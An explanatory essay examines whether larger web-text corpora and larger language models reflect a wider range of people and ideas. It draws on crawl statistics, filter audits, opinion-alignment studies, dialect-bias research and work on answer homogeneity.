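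Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, describes the phrase "stochastic parrot" as a warning to readers in *No, "AI" is not a Stochastic Parrot* (2026). In her account, people associate fluent language with intelligence and conclude that a fluent machine must be intelligent, and the phrase was meant to name that mistake. Cybernetic Forests' *On Flocks* (2026), an essay by a critic of the AI industry, likewise treats the original description as a guide to what one can reliably infer from a model's output. On this reading, the critique can hold even if the models are useful.

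Proofs and world models don't refute the warning, because a conclusion can be true even when fluency is a bad reason for believing it. Evidence that fluent answers are reliable enough to trust, on the questions people actually ask, could count against the warning. So could evidence that the phrase "stochastic parrot" leads people to distrust good answers more often than it protects them from bad ones, as Kempt and Lavie fear. Both questions are about readers, and researchers could answer them without deciding whether the machine understands anything.

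## Why might a larger collection of web text be no more diverse?

Bender and colleagues argued in their 2021 paper that size doesn't guarantee diversity, because text passes through several stages of selection before it enters a corpus. They thought every stage favours people whose views are already dominant. As long as the selection stays the same, collecting more text reproduces the same imbalance on a larger scale.

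They described four stages, with better evidence for some than for others:

| Stage | Who tends to drop out | Evidence in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Going online and writing | Older people, people in poorer countries, women on some sites | Surveys |
| Staying on a platform | Targets of harassment | An ethnographic study of Twitter |
| Crawling | Communities whose sites have few links | Inference from how crawlers find pages |
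| Filtering | LGBTQ people and others whose words look offensive to a filter | Inference from how the filters work |

### From people to training text

The first stage determines who writes text that a crawler could collect. Bender and colleagues noted that internet data overrepresents younger people and people in developed countries. They cited a 2016 Pew Research Center survey in which 67% of Reddit's users in the United States were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29, and surveys of Wikipedia's contributors in which only 8.8% to 15% were women or girls. These figures are old, and the 2016 survey doesn't show who uses Reddit in 2026.

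Reddit mattered because OpenAI built GPT-2's corpus from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and later trained GPT-3's quality filter to prefer pages that resembled this corpus, Wikipedia or books. But the surveys cover only users and contributors. A young man on Reddit may link to an article by an eighty-year-old woman, so the surveys don't directly show who wrote the text in the corpus.

Some people also stop writing or lose their accounts. Bender and colleagues cite a study by Jones that documents cases where Twitter suspended people who had received death threats but not the accounts that sent them. When these people leave, the site becomes less welcoming to others like them. The study does not show how often such suspensions happen or how much text they keep out of a corpus.

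People who feel unwelcome on the large platforms may set up their own sites, as some older bloggers who write against ageism have done. Crawlers find pages by following links, so they are less likely to reach a small circle of blogs that few other sites link to. Bender and colleagues inferred this from how crawlers work and did not look for the blogs in an actual crawl.

Finally, developers filter the pages a crawler collects. The makers of C4, the corpus Google used to train Switch-C, removed every page containing any of about 400 words, most of them related to sex. Bender and colleagues predicted that this would also remove pages by and for LGBTQ people, who use some of the same words in harmless ways. They wrote that the other effects of GPT-3's filter were "unmeasured (and thus unknown)". Researchers have since measured the effects of both filters.

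### Why a huge sample can still be wrong

Pollsters faced this problem long before language models existed. A survey can reach millions of people and still be wrong if those who answer differ from those who don't. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, worked out exactly how the error depends on sample size.

Take a population in which each person has a value $G$, such as 1 for supporting a candidate and 0 for not supporting them. Let $R$ be 1 for people in the sample and 0 for everyone else, and let $f$ be the fraction of the population in the sample. The sample average of $G$ equals the average of $RG$ over the whole population, divided by $f$. The error is therefore:

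$$\bar G_{\text{sample}}-\bar G=\frac{\overline{RG}}{f}-\bar G=\frac{\overline{RG}-f\,\bar G}{f}=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(R,G)}{f}$$

A covariance is a correlation $\rho$ multiplied by two standard deviations. The standard deviation of $R$ is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$, because $R$ is always 0 or 1. Writing $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of $G$ gives Meng's identity:

$$\text{error}=\rho\times\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}\times\sigma$$

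Here $\rho$ is the correlation between being in the sample and having the trait. Only random sampling reliably keeps it extremely close to zero in a large population. The identity follows from algebra alone, so it holds for every sample, provided the recorded answers are true.

Meng applied it to the US presidential election of 2016. Survey data suggested a correlation of about −0.005 between reporting one's vote and supporting Donald Trump, which looks negligible. Imagine a survey of 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, and suppose that half of all voters support Trump. A correlation of −0.005 then means that about 0.95% of Trump's supporters answer, compared with 1.05% of everyone else. The error is:

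$$-0.005\times\sqrt{\frac{0.99}{0.01}}\times 0.5\approx-0.025$$

The survey understates Trump's support by 2.5 percentage points, which is also the typical error of a random sample of 400 people. The usual margin of error assumes random sampling and comes to less than 0.1 points for 2.3 million answers, so anyone who relied on it would be very confident in a wrong result.

More generally, a biased sample is worth about as much as a random sample of this size:

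$$n_{\text{eff}}\approx\frac{f}{1-f}\times\frac{1}{\rho^2}$$

With a correlation of 0.05, a survey of half of all eligible voters, about 115 million people, is at best as accurate as 400 random answers. The formula includes the fraction surveyed, $f$, but not the number of people. If the survey reached 99% of voters with the same correlation, it would be as accurate as nearly 40,000 random answers. The statistics blog post *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021) similarly says that data on almost everyone can't be far wrong, but that even a small bias is very hard to overcome with less complete data. Meng calls trying to make up for poor quality with quantity "a doomed game".

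Nobody can calculate the correlation from the sample alone, because everyone in it has $R=1$. Pollsters can calculate it once they have the election results. Researchers have no equivalent results for checking a corpus, so they need outside figures, such as estimates of how many people speak each language, to find out how far the corpus departs from the population.

### A group's share and its amount of text

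Suppose that a group makes up 10% of people and writes 10% of everything that people write, but only 1% of a corpus of a billion tokens. The developers then collect a thousand times as much text in the same way:

| | Small corpus | Large corpus |
|---|---|---|
| All text | 1 billion tokens | 1 trillion tokens |
| The group's text | 10 million tokens | 10 billion tokens |
| The group's share of the corpus | 1% | 1% |
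| The group's share of people | 10% | 10% |

The group's share hasn't moved. But at 100,000 tokens per book, its text has grown from the equivalent of 100 books to 100,000.

Whether the larger corpus is more diverse depends on what "diverse" means. The larger corpus is no better in *representativeness*, which is how closely each group's share of a corpus matches its share of a stated population. But it may have much better *coverage*, meaning enough text from or about a group for a model to learn from, whatever the group's share. For example, 100,000 books can contain dialects, arguments and local history that are missing from 100.

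A group's share of the corpus and the amount of its writing there can both matter to users of a language model. If a user asks a general question and the model gives whichever view is most common in its corpus, the views of a group with a 1% share will seldom appear. If the user asks how people in the group see the question, the model needs to have learned from enough of their writing, and the amount of other text matters less.

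The example is consistent with Meng's identity. The error shrinks as $f$ grows if the correlation stays the same, but here the correlation gets stronger. In both corpora, a text by a member of the group is about eleven times less likely to be included than a text by anyone else. If the small corpus holds 0.001% of everything people write and the large one holds 1%, the correlation goes from about −0.001 to −0.03. This exactly cancels the gain from size, so the error stays at nine percentage points.

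The example assumes that the odds of inclusion stay the same as the corpus grows. A crawler that never reaches the group will still have none of its writing after collecting a thousand times as much text. If the new text is mostly reposts, the token count exaggerates the improvement in coverage. If it comes from different places, the group's share can rise or fall. Size doesn't guarantee diversity, because the odds can stay bad. But the 2021 paper's stronger claim, that size is "doomed to failure", holds only if the odds never improve.

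### Which pages the crawler reaches

Much of the text in training corpora comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that copies part of the web about once a month and gives the copies away. C4, for example, is a filtered version of one of these copies. *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024) describes Common Crawl as one of the most important sources for pretraining.

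A crawl takes in about three billion pages, so the crawler has to choose. According to Common Crawl, it gives priority to pages with high harmonic centrality, a measure of how easily one can reach a site from the rest of the web. If $d(u,v)$ is the smallest number of links that lead from site $u$ to site $v$, the score of $v$ is:

$$H(v)=\sum_{u\neq v}\frac{1}{d(u,v)}$$

Every site that links directly to $v$ adds 1 to $v$'s score. A site two links away adds 1/2, and a site with no path to $v$ adds nothing. A newspaper with links from thousands of sites gets a very high score, while each blog in a group of twenty that mostly link to one another gets a low one.

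Common Crawl's crawler does favour well-linked sites, as Bender and colleagues had inferred. Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* concludes that this makes the crawl less likely to include sites related to digitally marginalised communities. The conclusion is reasonable, but it does not establish how much less likely they are to be included. To measure that, researchers would need a list of such sites compiled without relying on links, and would then have to look for them in the crawl.

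*Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026), written by researchers at Common Crawl, models the web as a core of well-linked sites that the crawler always visits and a "shell" that it visits only some of the time. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 sites are in the core and that each crawl reaches a fifth of the rest. The crawler gets all 100 core sites and 180 of the other 900, so the core makes up 10% of the web but about 36% of the crawl.

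In the same model, collecting more can also make a collection more diverse. The first crawl finds every core site, so a second adds only shell sites. If no sites disappear, ten crawls will have found about 800 shell sites. Once developers remove the duplicates, the core's share falls to 11%, close to its true size. Growth can therefore correct the mix, but only for sites that the crawler has a fair chance of reaching. Paris and colleagues found that one coverage rate doesn't fit the whole shell, so some sites probably have a much worse chance than others. They also point out that no later filter can recover a page that the crawler never fetched.

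### Where languages drop out

Language is the easiest characteristic to follow from people to corpus, because software can identify it on most pages and outside figures exist. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) sets each language's share of Common Crawl beside its share of the world's speakers. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) quotes estimates of internet users by the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, and OBDILCI's *www state of multilingualism* estimates shares of all web pages. Together they show roughly where each language gains or loses ground:

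| Language | Speakers | Internet users | Web pages (OBDILCI's estimate) | Common Crawl pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 18.5% | 25.9% | 20.1% | 42.1% |
| Chinese | 14.3% | 19.4% | 19.0% | 5.6% |
| Spanish | 6.8% | 7.9% | 7.7% | 4.4% |
| Arabic | 4.1% | 5.2% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| German | 1.6% | 3.4% | 2.2% | 5.7% |

Arabic and Chinese speakers are well represented online, since both languages have a larger share of internet users than of speakers. If OBDILCI is right, they also publish plenty of pages, and most of the loss happens when the web is crawled. OBDILCI puts Chinese's share of the million most visited sites at only 2.8% and Arabic's at 1.6%, so a crawler that favours prominent sites would miss a lot of both.

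Other figures suggest that the loss happens before the web is crawled. W3Techs' *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) gives English 49.6% of websites in February 2026, more than twice its share of pages in OBDILCI's estimate. For Arabic, *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) cites a W3Techs figure of 0.6% from July. If that figure is right, Common Crawl has about the same share of Arabic as the web itself, and the loss happens when people decide where to publish and in which language. W3Techs counts websites while OBDILCI counts pages, which may explain some of the sixfold difference between their figures for Arabic. The imbalance in the crawl is well measured, but the stage that causes it is still disputed.

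English has become less dominant on the web since the "Stochastic Parrots" paper appeared. According to W3Techs, 60.4% of websites were in English at the start of 2021 and 63.6% a year later, but the share has since fallen to about half. In Common Crawl's July 2026 crawl, 40.6% of pages were in English and 0.65% in Arabic, according to *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP*.

Common Crawl has also begun to look for pages in other languages. Thom Vaughan, an engineer there, reports that 67 people have contributed more than 4,700 addresses to the crawler's starting list since October 2024. That is a tiny number next to three billion pages, although one address can lead to many others. Writing on Common Crawl's behalf, Skrenta (2026) says in *Q2 2026 Update* that the dataset should be "representative of the open web". Even a dataset that achieved this would represent what is on the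 open web rather than the world's people.

A small share of a crawl can still be a lot of text. Persian had 0.70% of the July crawl, or about 21 million pages if the crawl was its usual size, and *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* argues that a language with such a large presence doesn't simply lack digital text. *M-GATE* (2026) gives shares of 0.010% for Tagalog and 0.003% for Maltese, which would be about 300,000 and 90,000 pages. It also notes that the internet in the Philippines is mostly in English. Tagalog speakers have therefore probably written more of the crawl than Tagalog's share suggests.

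In the rarest languages, web text is scarce or missing as well as unrepresentative. Common Crawl's news archive gains millions of articles a month in the largest languages. *Infini-News* (2026) reports that it gains between a ten-thousandth and a millionth as many in some small languages, and that in some months the crawler finds none.

### What the filters remove

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, tested the prediction about C4. They rebuilt the corpus from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot, once with the list of banned words and once without it. A program that had learned from 60 million tweets then assigned each page to its most likely variety of English:

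| Variety of English | Pages that the list removed | Share of C4 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

The program uses only wording, with no information about authors, and it may be less reliable on web pages than on tweets. But the gap is large and fits the claim that the list mainly affects people outside the dominant group.

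These figures imply that African American English made up only about 0.11% of pages before the list removed any, so the list was not the main reason for the imbalance. There may be few such pages on the web, the crawler may have missed them, or C4's other filters may have removed them. One of those filters kept a page only if software rated it at least 99% likely to be in English, a test that pages in unfamiliar dialects might fail.

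Dodge and colleagues also checked 22 groups of identity terms and found that words for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", were the most likely to appear on pages that the list removed. They read a sample of 50 of these pages and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. So Bender and colleagues were right that the list would remove harmless pages about LGBTQ people, although most pages in this small sample were offensive or sexual. Across all subjects, only 31% of a sample of 100,000 removed pages were in clusters of largely sexual text. Other clusters were about medicine, law or politics.

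C4 also contained little English from poorer countries. Servers in the United States hosted 51.3% of the pages that Dodge and colleagues sampled. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States and Nigeria had 0.03%, even though tens of millions of people speak English in each country. This is weaker evidence than the dialect figures, because many websites are hosted outside their home country.

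In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt GPT-3's training-data filter from OpenAI's description. The filter is a classifier that distinguishes Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit from random Common Crawl pages. They ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers, a type of writing that is similar everywhere but comes from very different places.

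Articles from wealthier, better educated and more urban areas got higher scores. The average score rose by one percentage point with each of the following:

- 14 percentage points more people in urban areas
- 17 percentage points more adults with a degree
- a doubling of home values
- a quadrupling of the number of students

Each of these effects is small, but they add up. By the study's estimates, a school in an entirely urban county where 60% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs \$800,000 would score about 12 points higher than an otherwise similar school in an entirely rural county where 20% have degrees and a typical home costs \$100,000. All the factors together explained only 14% of the variation in scores between schools.

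Subject matter had a stronger effect. Opinion pieces about Trump and the election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food, while doubling an article's length added nine points. Some of wealthy urban schools' advantage may therefore come from what their students write about. The filter also gave similar scores to reliable and unreliable news outlets, and it ranked Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays below fan fiction.

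The text the filter was trained on helps explain what it selects. Gururangan and colleagues found that 1% of the websites in an open copy of the Reddit-based corpus supplied 75% of the documents, with the BBC and *The Guardian* at the top. Seven of the ten people mentioned most often in English Wikipedia were US presidents.

The two audits cover C4, which dates from 2019, and GPT-3, which dates from 2020. Developers have since changed their filters and added other data, so the audits' figures don't describe the corpora of 2026. The audits are still the best evidence that filtering can make a corpus less representative.

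### Does the mix change as a dataset grows?

To study the effect of growth, which an audit of one corpus can't show, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) compared two public collections of images and captions from Common Crawl in *Into the LAION's Den*: LAION-400M, with 400 million pairs, and LAION-2B-en, with two billion. They ran a hate speech classifier on 3.2 million captions from the smaller collection and 12.8 million from the larger one, and counted captions that were probably hateful, aimed at a particular group or aggressive.

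The rate was nearly 12% higher in the larger collection. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), an earlier version of the study, gives 0.298% for the smaller one, so the rate for the larger one would be about 0.33%. Both are roughly three captions in a thousand. The samples are big enough to rule out chance, but some of the classifier's scores are debatable. It gave a hate score of 90% to a headline complaining that Joe Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants.

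Something other than size may also have made the larger dataset more hateful. The makers of LAION had lowered the score that a caption needed to count as fitting its image from 0.30 to 0.28. Birhane and colleagues also suspect that the larger collection drew more heavily on low-quality parts of Common Crawl. Still, this is a realistic way for a dataset to grow, because developers who have used up the best pages often have to lower their standards to get more. The study shows that the mix can get worse as a dataset grows, but not that it has to. It also doesn't measure diversity, and a dataset could become both more hateful and more varied.

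Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, followed growth over a longer period. They audited almost 4,000 public datasets released between 1990 and 2024. The number of languages and countries kept rising, to 608 languages and 67 countries. To find out whether the data had also become more evenly spread, they used the Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality. If $n$ countries contribute amounts $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with an average of $\bar x$, it is:

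$$\text{Gini}=\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|x_i-x_j|}{2n^2\,\bar x}$$

The result is 0 if every country contributes the same amount, and close to 1 if one of many countries contributes almost everything. Multiplying every country's amount by a thousand doesn't change the result, just as the group's share of the imaginary corpus stayed at 1%.

Coverage had grown for a decade, but the data remained about as concentrated as before. The coefficient for the countries of the organisations that created text datasets was 0.92 and had not changed significantly since 2013. Organisations in North America and Europe had produced 93% of the text tokens, and those in Africa and South America less than 0.2%. Text had become more evenly spread across language families, but not across individual languages.

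These text datasets were for post-training, so the result doesn't carry over directly to web corpora. Longpre and colleagues also recorded where each organisation has its headquarters, not where the writers live. A Gini coefficient of zero would require as much text from Iceland as from India, so the coefficient doesn't measure whether each country's share of the text is proportional to its population.

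Conversations with chatbots, another source of post-training data, are lopsided too. *Whose Facts Count?* examined 600 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection. Of these, 76.3% were in English, and Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian had only one conversation each.

### From groups to viewpoints

Bender and colleagues also claimed that white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views are more common in English training data than in the general population. To test this directly, researchers would have to classify the views in a random sample of a corpus and compare them with a survey that uses the same categories. The audits instead measured languages, dialects, places and hateful wording, so the claim remains an inference from who writes the text and what the filters remove.

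The groups represented in a corpus only partly determine which views it contains. A corpus with few older writers probably contains few accounts of experiencing ageism, though it may include younger people's arguments against it. Members of a group also disagree with one another, so more text from them may add new views, but it may also repeat the same one.

Views also change over time, and new ones start with a small share of any corpus built up over years. Bender and colleagues warned of "value-lock", in which language models preserve older, less inclusive ways of talking about a subject. Their example is the Black Lives Matter movement. As it grew, Wikipedia's editors covered shootings of Black people more fully and quickly, and went back to write about earlier cases. A model trained earlier would have missed these changes. However, old text did not dominate C4. Dodge and colleagues estimated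 that 92% of its pages came from 2011 to 2019.

Filters can also remove dominant or hateful views. C4's list includes "swastika", "white power" and some racial slurs, so it removed pages by white supremacists, pages by the people they attack, and pages that quote such words to criticise them. To find out which views lost more pages, researchers would have to sort the removed pages by the views they express, not just count dialects or identity terms.

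## Do larger models reflect a wider range of people and ideas?

A model trained on a lopsided corpus doesn't necessarily give lopsided answers, because training also affects what the model does with its data. Researchers therefore test the answers. Size has different effects on the three things they study: whose opinions a model's default answers resemble, how well it serves speakers of different languages and dialects, and how much its answers vary when many would be acceptable.

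### Whose opinions do the answers resemble?

Opinion polls make a convenient test because they record how real people answered. Researchers give a model a multiple-choice question $q$ and read off the probability it assigns to each option. They then compare this distribution, $D_M(q)$, with the shares of a group's members who chose each option, $D_G(q)$. If the options form a scale with $N$ steps, a natural measure is the Wasserstein distance $W$, the average number of steps by which probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other:

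$$\text{match}(q)=1-\frac{W(D_M(q),D_G(q))}{N-1}$$

Suppose a question has four options, from "very worried" to "not worried at all", and a group's answers split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. A model that always answers "very worried" is off by an average of $0.3\times1+0.2\times2+0.1\times3=1$ step out of a possible 3, so its match with the group is $1-1/3\approx0.67$. Its match with a group that splits the opposite way is 0.33. The model can't fully match either group because it leaves out the disagreement within each.

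In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar and colleagues applied this measure to 1,498 Pew Research Center questions and 60 groups in the United States. The models' answers differed from the groups' about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. People over 65 and widowed people were among the groups the models matched worst. The model text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained with human feedback, expressed more than 99% approval of Joe Biden, a level of agreement not found in any large group of voters.

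Anthropic researchers extended the method to other countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus et al., 2023). They found that a model's default answers were closest to opinions in the United States and some European and South American countries. Asking a question in another language didn't reliably bring the answers closer to the opinions of that language's speakers.

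Later studies have also found that models reflect some countries better than others. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) tested eight models and found that they matched opinion best in countries such as the United States, Canada and Chile, and poorly in Myanmar and Egypt. Unlike Durmus and colleagues, it found that using the local language usually improved the match, doing so in over 82% of 240 comparisons. The models also matched recent opinions better than older ones, which is some evidence against the "value-lock" that Bender and colleagues feared. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou and colleagues, 2026) had models imitate the populations of 59 countries and found that the imitations were more accurate for richer and more technologically advanced countries. Training on human preferences brought no systematic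 improvement.

Part of the near-unanimity comes from how post-trained models choose between options. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked models to pick at random between equally likely options, and they gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. In some cases, the odds favoured that option by more than a million to one. A model may therefore correctly report that a country is evenly split on a question, yet give the same side's answer every time, so some researchers now ask for the percentages instead of a single answer.

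Imitating a population on request depends mostly on coverage. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) finds that scaling improves such imitations. The lowest error it reports for Myanmar is 0.48, on a measure where 0 is a perfect match, and the error falls by about 0.25 with every tenfold increase in computation. On a straight line, it would reach zero after

$$10^{0.48/0.25}\approx83$$

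times as much computation. But the error can't fall below zero, so the line has to flatten somewhere, perhaps well before then. The trend was also less regular for regions whose largest cities the training data seldom mentions.

Size seems less likely to change a model's default answer. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) compared three sizes in each of three model families, up to 235 billion parameters, and found no systematic link between size and the positions the models took. The language of the question can matter more. *Clash of Languages* (2026) compared 16 languages on 14 political topics and found that the same two languages could produce very different answers on one topic and similar or reversed ones on another.

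These differences also matter when nobody asks for the model's opinion. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had models summarise 1,000 people's opinions on a policy question, and every model represented minority opinions less well than other opinions. The minority's words were in the prompt, so missing training data can't be the whole explanation.

### Judging people by their dialect

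A chatbot can say nothing but good things about a group and still treat its members worse. Hofmann and colleagues tested this with a method from sociolinguistics, the matched guise, in which listeners judge the same speaker in two dialects. They took pairs of texts with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in standard American English, and asked language models what the person who wrote each text was like. For a trait $x$, such as "lazy", the score is an average over text pairs $t$:

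$$s(x)=\operatorname{mean}_t\;\ln\frac{P(x\mid t_{\text{African American}})}{P(x\mid t_{\text{standard}})}$$

A positive score means that the model links the trait more strongly with the African American version. The prompts never mention race.

The article appeared in *Nature* in 2024. Its preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), reports that models assigned less prestigious jobs to speakers of African American English. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a statement by the defendant, models convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of standard English. They also sentenced speakers of African American English to death more often. Recent models were mostly positive when asked directly about African Americans.

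Larger models and models trained with human feedback showed less open prejudice but more hidden prejudice. A model must recognise a dialect to discriminate against its speakers, and larger models process African American English better, so in this case greater knowledge of a group led to worse treatment of it.

The problem persists in models newer than those in that study. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) collected 144,402 judgements from 19 models that labelled texts for qualities such as anger and toxicity. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that the bias grows when a model is given two dialect versions of the same sentence together. That is worrying for uses like ranking job applications, though the side-by-side format might reveal the purpose of the test to a model, as it might to a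 person.

*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) points to causes in both the training data and post-training. Major corpora contain very little African American English, as the audit of C4 found. Reward models, the programs that score answers during post-training, also often give text in the dialect lower scores than other text, a problem that more data alone would not fix.

### Does the gap between languages close?

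Some of the best evidence on languages comes from a collection of more than 220,000 exam questions in 91 languages, each with an English translation. Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, tested whether larger models do relatively better in the original language. To keep missing local knowledge out of the comparison, they used only questions with the same answer everywhere, such as mathematics. Their statistical model of a correct answer was roughly:

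$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=\beta_0+\beta_1\ln(\text{size})+\beta_2\,\text{original}+\beta_3\,\ln(\text{size})\times\text{original}$$

Here "original" is 1 for a question in its original language and 0 for the English version. If $\beta_3$ is positive, the gap narrows as models grow. The estimate was slightly positive but too uncertain to rule out zero, so Romanou and colleagues found no reliable evidence of narrowing.

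Yet the average scores they publish mostly point toward narrowing. This is how many percentage points better each model did in English:

| Family | Smaller model | Gap | Larger model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 9.2 | 27 billion | 4.0 |
| Qwen 3 | 8 billion | 9.6 | 32 billion | 7.3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 16.3 | 70 billion | 10.1 |
| Aya Expanse | 8 billion | 16.5 | 32 billion | 13.0 |
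| Apertus | 8 billion | 9.2 | 70 billion | 9.2 |

The gap shrank in four families and stayed the same in the fifth. Five families are too few to establish a general rule, especially since their training data differed greatly. *Script Fragmentation and Format* (2025) found that the gap narrowed more for one language, Bengali, falling from about 30 points below English to about 10 in the Llama family and by similar amounts in two others.

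A small gap between what a model seems to have learned about a language and what it expresses when asked isn't always a good sign. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) measured this gap. In the least resourced languages, it was small at every model size because the models had learned so little that their answers were close to guessing.

Errors in a test can also produce a large gap between languages. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025), GPT-5 did 17.6% worse in French than in English, and some models did worse in French than in Swahili. The web has an enormous amount of French text, so faulty translations and scoring are likelier explanations than a lack of data. On INCLUDE-2.0, the best commercial model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, instead scored 5.6 points lower in English, even on questions with universal answers. Some of the machine translations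 into English are therefore probably faulty, and the true gaps may be somewhat larger than the ones in the table.

Size clearly helps people who use less-resourced languages in one practical respect, because small models do so badly in those languages. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) tested models on the knowledge that early reading lessons require. Qwen3.5 9B, the best model small enough to run on a phone or tablet, scored 91.7% in English and 51.9% in Kiswahili. The strongest models did well in both languages, but they cost the most to run, and schools in poorer areas are the least able to pay for them.

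Large models still seem to lack local knowledge more than reading ability. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) gave five models the same articles in 18 languages and asked questions about them. On average, the models scored only 0.016 lower in the less-resourced languages than in Portuguese. The losses are much larger when the answer isn't in the text. Commercial models in INCLUDE-2.0 scored 14.5 points lower on facts known mainly from local sources, such as regional dishes and folk customs, than on well-documented facts about the same regions. On 13.6% of the regional questions, the models as a group did no better than chance in either language. Among countries with many questions, Ghana and Nigeria had the highest shares of these questions.

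*NaijaFacts* (2026) found the same pattern within Nigeria. Leading models did best in English, then in Nigerian Pidgin, then in Hausa and Igbo, and worst in Yorùbá. This order follows how much of each language is on the web. Two small models adapted for Nigerian languages did far worse than the large general ones. A bigger model can therefore serve a language better than a specialised small one, even if the language's share of the corpus hasn't changed.

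### The same answer for everyone

A model could know the views and customs of every community and still give everyone the same answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of this. It collected 26,070 real requests with many possible good answers, such as "Write a metaphor about time", and tested more than 70 models on 100 of them. Each model answered each request 50 times, with settings meant to produce variety.

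To compare answers, they used a program that turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two answers with lists $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

A value of 1 means the lists point in exactly the same direction. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as close, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Models from DeepSeek and OpenAI described an iPhone case with some of the same phrases, including "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models gave identical mottos for a self-help page. The 50 most similar answers to a request usually came from about eight of the 25 models in the main analysis.

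Jiang and colleagues mention that answers to unrelated requests have a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2, but this is a low baseline for judging a score of 0.8. Any two sensible metaphors about time will be more similar than answers to unrelated requests, since both are short English sentences about time. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison using pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas. These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of them scored above 0.8. Ordinary pairs of answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so there was still an effect, but it was much smaller than the original comparison suggests.

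Schaeffer and colleagues also disputed the most famous example. Jiang and colleagues had described the models' metaphors about time as two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". When Schaeffer and colleagues labelled answers from 43 of the original models, 90.2% mentioned a river and only 3.3% mentioned weaving. This refutes the two-cluster description, but it makes the answers to this request look even more alike. Answers were more varied on most of the other topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

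The Hivemind study lacked a human comparison. People also like to compare time to a river, and have done so since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that chatbots had written most of them.

One-word answers avoid both the similarity program and this contamination, because psychologists recorded people's answers to such questions years before chatbots existed. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 models to name a tree, a tool and so on, in 96 categories, eight times each. Some of the results next to those of American students from about 2004:

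| | Models | People's first answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Oak" as a tree | 95% | 31% |
| "Orange" as a fruit | 0.4% | 14% |
| "Tomato" as a vegetable | 0.2% | 11% |
| Most common answer, average of 20 categories | 69% | 36% |

The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20 categories. When asked simply to pick a word, the models gave "serendipity" 46% of the time. The comparison isn't perfect, since the students were listing as many examples as they could, but the instructions alone are unlikely to explain differences this large. The students were also a narrow group, and a broader one would probably have given more varied answers.

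Larger models don't seem to reflect a wider range of people and ideas. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models in *NoveltyBench* and found that larger models often gave less varied answers than smaller ones in the same family. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) found that models' answers became less diverse over three years of releases. Parikh saw a decline in four of six companies' models, but some of Anthropic's newest models became more diverse, so the trend isn't inevitable.

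Users can get more variety by asking for it, up to a point. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 34%. But Parikh found that when 44 models were asked for an *unusual* fruit, most answers were still either durian (44%) or rambutan (34%).

### Where the sameness comes from

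Jiang and colleagues did not determine the cause. Three possible causes are the web text that all these models share, post-training that favours typical answers, and training on other models' output. Their effects are hard to separate in a commercial chatbot, but some developers publish a copy of the model after each stage of training, which could help.

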